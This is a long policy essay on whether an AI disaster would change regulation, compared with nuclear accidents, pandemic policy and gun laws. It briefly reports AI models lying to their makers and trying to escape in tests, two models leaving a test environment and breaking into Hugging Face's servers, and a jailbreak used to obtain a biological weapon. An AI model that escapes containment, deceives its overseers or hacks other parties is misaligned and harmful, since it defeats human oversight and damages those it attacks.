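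An individual company is much more vulnerable than the industry. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as Nolan reported. In June the administration used export controls to restrict the company's two most advanced models. Neither action followed a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have seen government intervention coming, and that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. The Pentagon also announced that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, which would make it easier to drop one developer after an accident and keep using the others.

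## The view that a disaster would change little or bring the wrong response

Some of the people most worried about AI expect little good to come of a disaster. In 2022 a colleague of Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk, guessed that a large AI disaster in 2023 would have an 85% chance of having no major effect on humanity's prospects, a 12% chance of making them a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better. The colleague had very little confidence in these numbers. Supporters of this view have several reasons for it, some much better than others.

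### Reading a disaster through existing beliefs

Soares reasoned from COVID-19. In early 2021 he advised people who worry about catastrophic risks to press governments for better policy on dangerous pathogens, as practice for AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he concluded that their efforts had achieved almost nothing. He thought pathogen policy should have been easier than AI policy, because only a few researchers wanted to do gain-of-function work and no big industry depended on it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is harder to follow. If governments couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, he saw little hope that they would manage something harder after an AI disaster.

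The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at an easy task and still succeed at a harder one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, listed some successes, including the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the tracking of dangerous asteroids. Another commenter had found pandemic policy in Britain easy to influence. But hardly anyone had a financial reason to oppose fixing computers or tracking asteroids. A reader of Soares's post recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, which suggests that AI would be hard to restrict because many people want it.

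Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, objected that Soares had looked only at governments. They had always hoped that a warning shot would change what AI companies did, especially companies that already took the risk seriously.

Committed partisans seldom change sides after an accident. *Controversy and Politics*, which draws on work by Mazur from 1981, reports that very few supporters of nuclear power joined its opponents after Three Mile Island. Opponents took the accident as proof that serious accidents will happen, while supporters replied that nobody had died and that the safety system had worked despite many kinds of error. Public opinion shifted a great deal over the same period, so most people who changed their minds presumably had no firm view before.

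Legislators may even do the opposite of what reformers expect. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that in American states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant effect on laws tightening them. This is some of the best evidence for the pessimists because it is based on laws rather than opinions.

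Guns divided the American parties long before those shootings, but AI doesn't yet seem to divide people the same way. In the seven countries surveyed for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), political ideology made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulated, while people who saw AI as a high risk wanted regulation more. A disaster could quickly make AI a partisan issue if one party defended the company responsible.

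People without a firm view may never learn that AI caused the harm. A campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines a system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some commentators are asking whether hospitals should keep such patients alive.

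Repeated incidents may also dull the public's reaction. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, people said around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people were indifferent. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, some social media users called it a marketing stunt, and others said it meant little because models have no intentions. These were replies to one journalist's posts, so they show how some people dismissed the event but not how common that reaction was.

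A clear enough event can still change minds, even in government. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of how people on both sides of the argument over violent video games treat new evidence, gives the example of Angela Merkel's coalition in Germany. The coalition postponed the closure of the country's nuclear plants by 12 years, then reversed that policy a year later, after Fukushima. But the threshold for committed partisans is probably very high, because most will find some way to discredit the evidence.

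### Building more AI in response

An alarming event can persuade people that a technology is important without persuading them to restrain it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year Congress had approved large sums for education, and by 1959 it had tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research. A reader of Soares's post gave an earlier example. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned that an atomic bomb might be possible, Western governments took the warning seriously and built one.

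An AI disaster is more likely than most technological disasters to prompt calls for a more advanced version of the same technology, because AI can also be used to defend against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist with an AI-made biological weapon, who may have had to "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safeguards. The developer could then say that the jailbreak worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, and that the remedy is a more intelligent model.

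People made similar arguments after the July 2026 intrusion. Hugging Face couldn't use the leading American models to analyse the attack, because their safeguards blocked requests that looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026) that defenders need unrestricted open models, which anyone can download and run. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the United States to support open models that could compete with China's. Within a week Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

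Delangue and Lohn may well be right that security teams need capable models if hackers have them, and better defences would lower a real risk. But the response is misdirected when developers use defence to justify making models more capable in general, since that may increase the danger of losing control of them. Governments have other options, such as giving security teams special access to existing models. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Kahn and Forlini that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them", and he expects governments to restrict open models and then take on more of the defence themselves.

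The response would probably depend a good deal on what kind of disaster comes first. A foreign attack that used AI would look more like Sputnik, a rival's success to which the obvious answer was to catch up. An accident with an American company's own product would look more like Three Mile Island, a failure at home that few people thought called for building more reactors.

### Rules that miss the danger

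Several readers of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* thought that if legislators did act against developers, this could go wrong too. One expected Congress to ban or require things by criteria that made sense to Congress, which might accidentally outlaw some of the methods most likely to make AI safe. The same reader feared that many researchers would stop asking whether their work was right once they knew it was legal.

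A disagreement under Soares's post illustrates how easily a popular measure could backfire. One reader was encouraged that many American senators already wanted to break up the large technology companies, arguing that governments find it easier to do what they already know how to do. Another objected that a break-up would intensify the race between developers and leave each of them less time for safety.

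Rules can also apply to the wrong stage of development. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. One of the two models in the July intrusion was unreleased, so a law requiring a certificate before release would not have covered it.

Rules adopted after an AI disaster may not cover armed forces at all. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the strongest public pressure over nuclear technology was against its military use, which nevertheless stayed largely free of regulation. After an AI disaster, the commenter suggested, the public might lose the right to buy AI chips while the laboratories carried on. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes how countries should respond together to AI incidents, but military targeting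 is outside its scope. When it applies its criteria to ten incidents, it discards the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets for that reason. But governments can restrain their own armed forces when they want to. They have limited nuclear arsenals by treaty and destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons under international inspection.

Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules or work in secret. The strictest rules would probably come from the countries that were already most careful, and could slow cautious researchers more than reckless ones.

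Even well-informed legislators might not know what to require. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers concluded that it had probably started in damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast those engineers with AI companies, which usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it.

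That is a serious handicap, but a rule can limit the damage from a model that nobody understands. Sridhar Iyer of the security company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that security controls should sit outside the model and work regardless of the instructions it receives. For example, a law could require developers to cut dangerous tests off from the internet, and an inspector could check that they had done so.

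### Controls that come too late

The security expert Bruce Schneier believes that the chance to control AI has already passed. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, written for Foreign Policy soon after the July intrusion, he called all the usual proposals "futile", including export controls, limits on who may use a model, kill switches and a pause in research. Most would apply in only one country, and most would do nothing about models that people run on their own computers. He estimated that American companies had a technical lead of a few months at most. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, an open model that he thought rivalled the American models in performance.

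Schneier also argued that older and smaller models can catch up without retraining. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that controls what goes into the model and what happens to its output. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release. The Czech company Aisle then reproduced Mythos's results using a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. If that is typical, legislators who acted after a disaster would be trying to restrict abilities that many people already had.

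He is surely right about models that are already in circulation, because no law can recall a file that people have copied. But his list includes both blocks on certain requests, which have no effect on a downloaded model, and limits on chips or training, which could affect models that nobody has built yet. A reader of Soares's post pointed out that the supply of advanced chips depends on a few countries, so a few governments acting together could shape AI development everywhere, at least for a time. A commenter on LessWrong thought regulation might work surprisingly well if building powerful AI took expensive, specialised machines, but would fare as badly as bans on strong encryption have if people could do it on an old laptop.

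The leading open models still come from companies with a great deal of computing power, which favours the second possibility for now. That may change, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. The second possibility would also require cooperation between the United States and China, and Schneier considers global regulation close to impossible today.

Even a lead of a few months has some value. Platformer notes that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can suspend a hacker's account and call the police, which nobody can do with an open model. Defenders with early access could use those months to find and repair flaws. Schneier's evidence is also mostly about hacking, so we can't infer much from it about whether governments could still prevent the training of systems far more capable than today's.

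### Hoping for a disaster and preparing for one

Some advocates of AI safety openly hope for a warning shot. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expresses sympathy for people who would like the first dangerous system to fail after killing 10 million people instead of everyone. The campaigner who imagined the intensive-care deaths finds such hopes callous, because the purpose of the work is to prevent disasters. Such hopes also tempt people to put off the slow work of persuasion, in the belief that a disaster will do it for them.

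Counting only lives, a disaster that killed ten million people, about 0.12% of the world's population, would save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. But nobody knows whether it would lower the chance at all. Soares's colleague guesses that a disaster is four times as likely to make matters a lot worse as to make them a lot better, and the victims would not have consented. One reply to the campaigner proposed hoping for windows of opportunity instead, and the release of ChatGPT opened one without a disaster.

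The campaigner thinks warning shots will work only to the extent that people have prepared for them. The public would need to know beforehand what sort of event would be evidence of danger and how to respond. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that people commit to particular responses before they know whom the event will embarrass. Such preparation is the best answer to the worry about existing beliefs, because those beliefs depend partly on what people have heard before the event.

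The way an incident is presented at the time may also help it draw a response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that the July intrusion alarmed American officials partly because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. Earlier incidents, including the theft of hundreds of millions of records from the Mexican government, had drawn little attention. This explanation is plausible, but the intrusion was also more serious in one respect, because a model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

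A commenter under Soares's post estimated the chance that a response to a warning shot would avert a catastrophe that was otherwise coming. The estimate multiplied four guesses: a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that safety advocates have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan then averts the catastrophe. The result is about 0.66%, which the commenter considered high for such a difficult problem. If advocates were certain to have a good plan, the result would double to 1.3%. The 5% is the weakest guess, and if it is too low, preparation would be worth far more.

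Governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies. China's system for responding to natural disasters and severe accidents also covers AI security incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But a plan for one expected disaster can fail in another. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations made no allowance for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) therefore recommends building abilities useful in many crises. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that very fast AI progress would leave less time to adapt.

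A government could handle the emergency well and still have no good law ready, so it needs to prepare legislation as well as an emergency response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its research questions whether researchers could stage controlled demonstrations convincing enough to serve as warning shots, which would avoid the moral objection. However, companies that want fewer restrictions can also prepare, and preparation would help them too.

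### Which of these claims history can test

The claim about existing beliefs is fairly easy to test, because polls and voting records show what people thought and did before and after an accident. Historians can also compare the rules that followed with the causes of the accident, and check whether the rules covered military activities.

Past accidents are a poor test of whether a disaster would speed up AI development. The nuclear and chemical industries could hardly offer more reactors or plants as protection against meltdowns or gas leaks. Arms races are a closer comparison, but they usually start with fear of a rival rather than an accident. Schneier's claim is harder still to test against past accidents, because a reactor, unlike software, can't be copied at almost no cost and sent around the world within hours.

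Someone defending Soares's pessimism about governments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post explained that he considers AI a harder problem than any governments have solved, so their success with asteroids or the Y2K bug would not reassure him. On that reasoning, no past success could prove him wrong, though repeated failures on easier problems would support his view.

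## Did reactor accidents end the growth of nuclear power?

The last reactor order that American utilities would place for decades came in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. That timing doesn't fit very well with the belief that accidents can stop an industry, a belief based largely on American nuclear power.

### American orders before Three Mile Island

New orders for reactors in the United States had fallen to a trickle well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of all the reactors they had ordered, according to Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, who examined whether the accident was to blame for the industry's decline. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, so the accident can't explain them. The cancellations included every reactor ordered after 1973. Many of those orders were cancelled after the accident,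 which may have contributed.

Weak demand for electricity explains much of why nuclear power stopped growing. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. After the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3%. Utilities and the government had planned for the old rate. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met average demand in 2016, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

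Utilities therefore had far more power stations than they needed. They normally aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than customers use at the year's peak. This margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to build another power station of any kind.

Reactors were also becoming harder to pay for. They cost a lot to build and little to run, so interest rates matter more for them than for gas plants. American rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at that rate and repaid nothing during five years of construction would owe about $2.5 billion. Builders often started work with as little as 10% of the design complete, which led to expensive changes later. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to cover overruns that utilities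 had been able to pass on to customers.

Costs also rose in France, West Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries that had built 58% of the world's power reactors. He found that both costs and the pace of building began to worsen in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame the accident much more. They point out that utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before it, but abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. They estimate the total effect using synthetic control, a method that combines data from other countries to model a United States where the accident never happened. The modeled country resembles the real one until the date of the accident, but ends up with about 200 more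 reactors.

The method works only if nothing else set the United States apart after 1979, but much else did, including the 1978 law and the utilities' huge surplus of capacity. The wave of abandoned projects also came when interest rates were highest. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that nuclear power could have supplied about 94% of the American grid, compared with the actual 18%. That is hard to believe, because the industry had received no lasting orders since 1973.

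Koomey and Hultman accept that the Three Mile Island accident led to new safety rules, which raised costs and delayed some of the plants being built. It probably caused the cancellation of some projects that would otherwise have survived, and it made a recovery less likely. But orders had already stopped growing before the accident. If an AI accident happened in 2026, developers would be in nearly the opposite situation, with sales growing fast and customers waiting for more computing power.

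### What happened to public support

American opinion turned quickly against nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Support fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident in 1979, according to Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020), though some of that fall may have come before the accident. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% immediately after Chernobyl, and the share with a negative opinion rose from 32% to 44%.

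The Finnish figures appear in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a 2024 study by the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang, which also quotes Gallup polls from before and after Fukushima. The share of Americans who favoured nuclear energy fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, but was back to 61% in a more recent Gallup poll. The Revelator, an environmental news site, complains that Gallup didn't ask people whether they had heard of Chernobyl, Fukushima or Three Mile Island. That is a reasonable objection to reading the 61% as informed support, but if people have forgotten the accidents, they are no longer part of a backlash against them.

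Public support for nuclear power is also a poor predictor of construction. In 2010, 62% of Americans favoured it, but the country hadn't started building a reactor in about 30 years. Losing public trust can stop an industry from expanding, but regaining that trust doesn't restart growth if the product is too expensive.

### Two estimates of the effect on construction worldwide

In its article on AI's "Chernobyl moment", CNAS quotes two statistics that make accidents look very damaging to the nuclear industry. Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

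These figures most likely come from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) describes a database of every nuclear power plant built worldwide between 1965 and 2000, along with nearly 75 accidents and facts about each country's wealth and energy supply. In a 2012 academic article, he analysed the causes of plant construction with a logit model, a standard method for estimating how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Both accidents had a large and statistically significant effect. If the 72% comes from this model, it probably describes a fall in a typical country's chance of building a plant, rather than in the number of reactors.

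Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, got a different result using data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009. She measured how many megawatts of new capacity each country started building each year, and tried to explain this using the previous year's figure, the previous year's energy consumption, and three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a little-known one at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. Since nobody knows how long the effect of an accident lasts, she tested 41 possible durations for Lucens, 31 for Three Mile Island and 24 for Chernobyl. For each country she tried all 30,504 combinations and kept the one that fitted best. She then pooled the countries.

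Csereklyei found that Chernobyl clearly reduced nuclear construction worldwide, but she could not distinguish the effect of Three Mile Island from zero. She writes that without Chernobyl countries would have had 82% more new capacity under construction in an average affected year. She got this figure by treating her coefficient of −0.82 as a percentage, although she measured construction on a logarithmic scale. Converted correctly, the coefficient means that Chernobyl reduced construction by about 56%, so there would have been about 127% more without the accident. The estimated reduction shrank to about 42% when she allowed for a steady downward trend over the whole period.

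When Csereklyei analysed the United States alone, she found that Three Mile Island had a very strong effect that lasted until her data end in 2009. She found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation, which is some evidence against Koomey and Hultman. But her variable for the accident equals one in every year from 1979 onwards, so it also captures the effects of the surplus of power stations, the new competitors and anything else that discouraged construction over those 30 years.

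Differences in method could explain why the two researchers disagree about Three Mile Island's effect on the rest of the world. Fuhrmann's database covers every country, including those that considered nuclear power but never built a plant, whereas Csereklyei studied only countries that had built one. An accident might well deter newcomers more than countries that already have engineers, suppliers and a suitable grid, and Fuhrmann concluded that Fukushima would mainly discourage newcomers. Fuhrmann's yes-or-no outcome also records only whether a country built plants, while Csereklyei's measure reflects how much it built.

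Timing may matter more, because construction starts around the world had already fallen sharply from 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Csereklyei's model controls for the previous year's starts, so it attributes part of the later slump to the earlier one. Simply comparing the years before and after 1979 would attribute the whole slump to the accident. However, she lacked data on most of the plants that builders abandoned after Three Mile Island, so she left them out. This understates the boom before the accident, and therefore the fall.

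Her search for the best-fitting durations has a drawback too, because some of the thousands of possible combinations will fit by chance. In one result, the Lucens accident reduced construction in China until 2004, and she calls such results highly questionable. Neither method can easily separate the effect of Chernobyl from the effects of other changes in 1986. Oil prices collapsed at about that time, for example, which made the alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. Every country heard about Chernobyl in the same week, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

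Chernobyl probably reduced reactor construction in much of the world, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence that Three Mile Island reduced it outside the United States is weak, and CNAS should not have presented the 72% figure without warning that another study had found no effect.

### How coal and oil interests used Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues studied the number of operating reactors in 34 countries and found that, after Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies and at most 0.3 in the other countries. In 1985, the year before the accident, democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

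The number of operating reactors responds slowly to events because reactors take years to build. Even the quickest American ones begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five. The number in the United States rose steeply until Chernobyl and then stopped rising, because utilities had been finishing reactors ordered by 1973 and ran out of them in the late 1980s. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the study from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, wrongly concludes from this count that Chernobyl ended American construction and that Three Mile Island had very little effect. Scientific American's figures have the same weakness. They show about 20 reactors a year coming into service in the 15 years before Chernobyl but only four a year five years after it, and builders would have had to start many of the missing reactors before the accident.

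The contrast between democracies and other countries may also have more than one cause. Most of the democracies were rich countries where demand for electricity had slowed. Csereklyei notes that the oil crises did not have the same effect in the Soviet bloc, which had its own oil and gas and fixed its own prices.

Makarin and colleagues have more original evidence on how rival industries behaved. They traced political donations from 381 American fossil-fuel companies. Relative to donations from companies in other industries, the fossil-fuel donations rose by about 40% in the election cycle of the accident and stayed higher until the late 1990s, though the estimates are barely distinguishable from chance. A rise of about 145% followed Fukushima.

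Members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely than others to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before it. The change appeared mainly on close votes, where between 40% and 60% of members voted yes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more articles against nuclear power after it, although fossil-fuel companies didn't buy more advertisements.

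In Britain, nuclear power's rival was coal. Margaret Thatcher's government had defeated a long miners' strike a year before Chernobyl and saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on the miners. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After the accident, each of these MPs made, on average, about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months compared with other MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the MPs sponsored by mining unions did not start to talk more about health or clean water, so general concern for public safety is an unlikely explanation.

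It is much less certain that any of this reduced construction. Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear power, and a central board made most of the decisions. In the United States, the lobbying after 1986 could have blocked a recovery but could not have caused a slump that began in the 1970s. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a disaster gives an opportunity to people who already wanted to harm an industry, some of whom will be its competitors. In AI, those competitors could include other developers, who might lobby for rules that mostly hurt the company responsible for the disaster.

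### The cost of building fewer reactors

In the same study, Makarin and colleagues estimated how many years of life were lost because of the slowdown. Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, which pollute the air. The researchers used satellite data to measure how much the air in nearby cities cleared after a new nuclear plant opened, and converted the improvement into life expectancy. They estimated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. They then multiplied 0.301 fewer reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 missing reactors and about 318 million lost years of life.

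They warn readers not to take this number literally. Their pollution data begin in 2001, fifteen years after Chernobyl, and they could not estimate the value of any meltdowns that the slowdown prevented. The calculation also appears to multiply the benefit of a whole plant by a number of reactors, although many plants have several reactors. And it assumes that growth would have continued at the earlier rate, which is very doubtful given the state of American order books.

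Even so, the slowdown could easily have killed more people than the radiation. If Chernobyl eventually causes 9,000 deaths, the upper figure in the World Health Organization's report, and each death shortens a life by 30 years, the total is 270,000 years, less than a thousandth of the study's estimate of 318 million. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the extra air pollution would still have done more harm than the fallout. The Marginal Revolution post suggests that the study relies on a pollution index at the high end of the range, but treats this broader conclusion as almost certain.

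The slowdown also left democracies with older reactors, because operators kept existing ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues find that older reactors have more accidents. To the extent that Chernobyl caused the slowdown, the reaction was partly misdirected, because it replaced a feared source of harm with a more familiar and deadlier one. A halt in AI development could do similar hidden harm if it delayed better medicines, although the comparison depends on how dangerous continued development would be.

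### Why Italy and Germany closed their plants and France did not

Italy went furthest after Chernobyl. It held a referendum in 1987 and shut all four of its nuclear plants. It had so few that it could replace their electricity without great difficulty.

Germany had much more to lose, since its reactors generated about 18% of its electricity, but its politicians had been arguing about closure for years. A government had decided in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives shortly before the Fukushima accident. According to Poberejsky and Gex, her government cancelled the extensions three days after the accident, and within three months it had committed itself to closing every reactor by 2022. Scientists had hardly begun to study the causes. Csereklyei considers it debatable how much of the decision was strategy and how much was due to approaching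 elections. The government could return to a policy that Germany had dropped a few months earlier, so in Kingdon's terms it had a proposal ready when the policy window opened.

Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by Jarvis and others that closing the first half of Germany's reactors cost German society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €35 to €100 per resident, largely because power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. The last reactor closed in April 2023, a little behind schedule, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*, a case study of technologies that societies have declined to use, estimates that resistance to nuclear power in some countries costs billions or tens of billions of dollars a year and leads to thousands or tens of thousands of deaths.

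By the mid-1980s reactors supplied 65% to 70% of France's electricity, so France could not have copied Germany or Italy without giving up most of its supply. French opponents of nuclear power also had no strong party on their side. France kept building after Three Mile Island and finished its programme after Chernobyl, but it too started fewer reactors in later years. Csereklyei's explanation is that France had built so many reactors that it sometimes had to run them below full power. This is a better explanation than her figures taken at face value, which would mean that Chernobyl reduced new construction in France even more than in Germany.

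This pattern held in other countries too. Csereklyei found that countries which had recently started reactors were more likely to start others, even after she allowed for their energy use. She found no link between a capital city's distance from Chernobyl and how long its country paused construction. Ukraine, for example, suffered some of the worst contamination but still gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute. Of its 15 Soviet-era reactors, 12 were due to reach the end of their planned 30-year lives by 2020, but the government chose to upgrade them and keep them running, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing Nuclear Energy?*.

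Some governments promised to close their plants and then did little about it. After Three Mile Island, Swedish voters chose in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, and that party leaders called it mostly for short-term political reasons. After the vote, the government allowed new plants to load fuel and others to be built. At the end of 2010, about two-thirds of Sweden's reactors were still running.

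This suggests that dependence protects an industry better than a good safety record does. Countries that relied heavily on their reactors kept them, even if an accident had badly hurt the country, while countries that could do without reactors were freer to respond to public fear. If AI follows the same course, a disaster would be much more likely to stop it before businesses, hospitals and armies depend on it than afterwards.

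### The revival

Nuclear power hardly grew for decades after these accidents, but it did not collapse worldwide. The world had 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Total capacity also rose after Chernobyl, though more slowly than before (GZERO Media, 2026). Construction starts fell from about 19 reactors a year between the mid-1960s and early 1980s to the low single digits in the 1990s and early 2000s.

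The pause lasted longer in some countries than in others. Csereklyei estimates that Chernobyl's negative effect ended in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, but continued in Germany, Belgium and Canada until at least 2009. She found no such effect in Japan. Finland halted its plans after Chernobyl, but in 2005 it became the first European country to start building an EPR, a new type of large reactor.

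Fukushima interrupted a recovery in nuclear power that was just beginning, and some countries have since reversed their early reactions. Soon after the Fukushima accident, Hultman and Koomey (2013) warned in *Three Mile Island* against blaming it for all the industry's troubles, because nuclear power already faced serious economic obstacles worldwide. Japan reacted most strongly, suspending operations at all 54 of its reactors. It began restarting them in 2015, and 14 were back in service by the end of 2024. In early 2025 the government dropped its stated aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. In 2025 Belgium repealed its phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a draft law to allow reactors again.

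Three Mile Island shows that an accident may have little to do with a plant's eventual fate. The accident destroyed the second reactor but left the first undamaged. After six years of legal challenges and technical work, the first reactor restarted in 1985. It ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it, although its licence was valid until 2034.

Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022), in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, attribute the closure to economics. Hydraulic fracturing had made Pennsylvania's natural gas so cheap that from 2014 the reactor could not win a place in the regional auction for future electricity supply. The state's clean energy subsidies excluded nuclear power. When legislators proposed to include it, the American Petroleum Institute helped pay for a campaign against a "nuclear bailout", and the bill never reached a vote. Few residents celebrated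 the closure or protested against it. In a March 2019 poll, 55% of Pennsylvania voters thought nuclear energy should be part of the state's long-term plans.

Five years later, in late 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from the reactor once it restarted, to power its AI data centres, according to Pendleton. Google made a similar agreement for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The technology companies' need for large amounts of steady power helped the reactor more than 40 years without another American meltdown had.

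The American government now wants to build new reactors as well as restart old ones. President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. In testimony to Congress, Wagner (2026) described the aim as an increase from 100 gigawatts of capacity to 400 by 2050, with at least ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the effort to build faster for AI, arguing that some of the proposals would weaken long-established safety rules and limits on acceptable risk. If the report is right, demand from the AI industry is undoing some of the caution that the nuclear industry learned from accidents.

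Cost remains the main obstacle. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took 11 years to build and cost $35 billion, $17 billion over budget, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a group that campaigns against energy regulation. China built 13 reactors over roughly the same period and has another 33 under construction. Energy Connects' *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* finds that the countries with the best prospects have strong government support and companies that never stopped building. The American slump began for mostly economic reasons and then made the economics worse, because the industry lost experience during the long pause. AEI's *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* counted more than 80 reactors under construction worldwide and none in the United States, even though most Americans once again supported nuclear power.

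## Did reactor accidents make nuclear power safer?

The accident at Three Mile Island changed how American companies ran their reactors without ending nuclear power in the country. The government and the industry both adopted new rules within about two years, so the reforms easily pass the first test of effective regulation. It is harder to say how well the rules were enforced, and harder still to say whether they made another meltdown less likely.

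### What the government changed after Three Mile Island

President Jimmy Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission mainly blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The operators could have closed a second valve behind the one that stuck open if they had understood what was happening.

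According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, reactor operators before the accident were trained for routine work and minor faults, which had set procedures, but not for unfamiliar emergencies. They needed only a high-school education and two years of experience in power plants, including one year at a nuclear plant. The pass mark in the licensing exam was 70%, and people who barely passed got no extra teaching.

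The NRC's own $3 million inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, was no less critical. It described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Both inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority.

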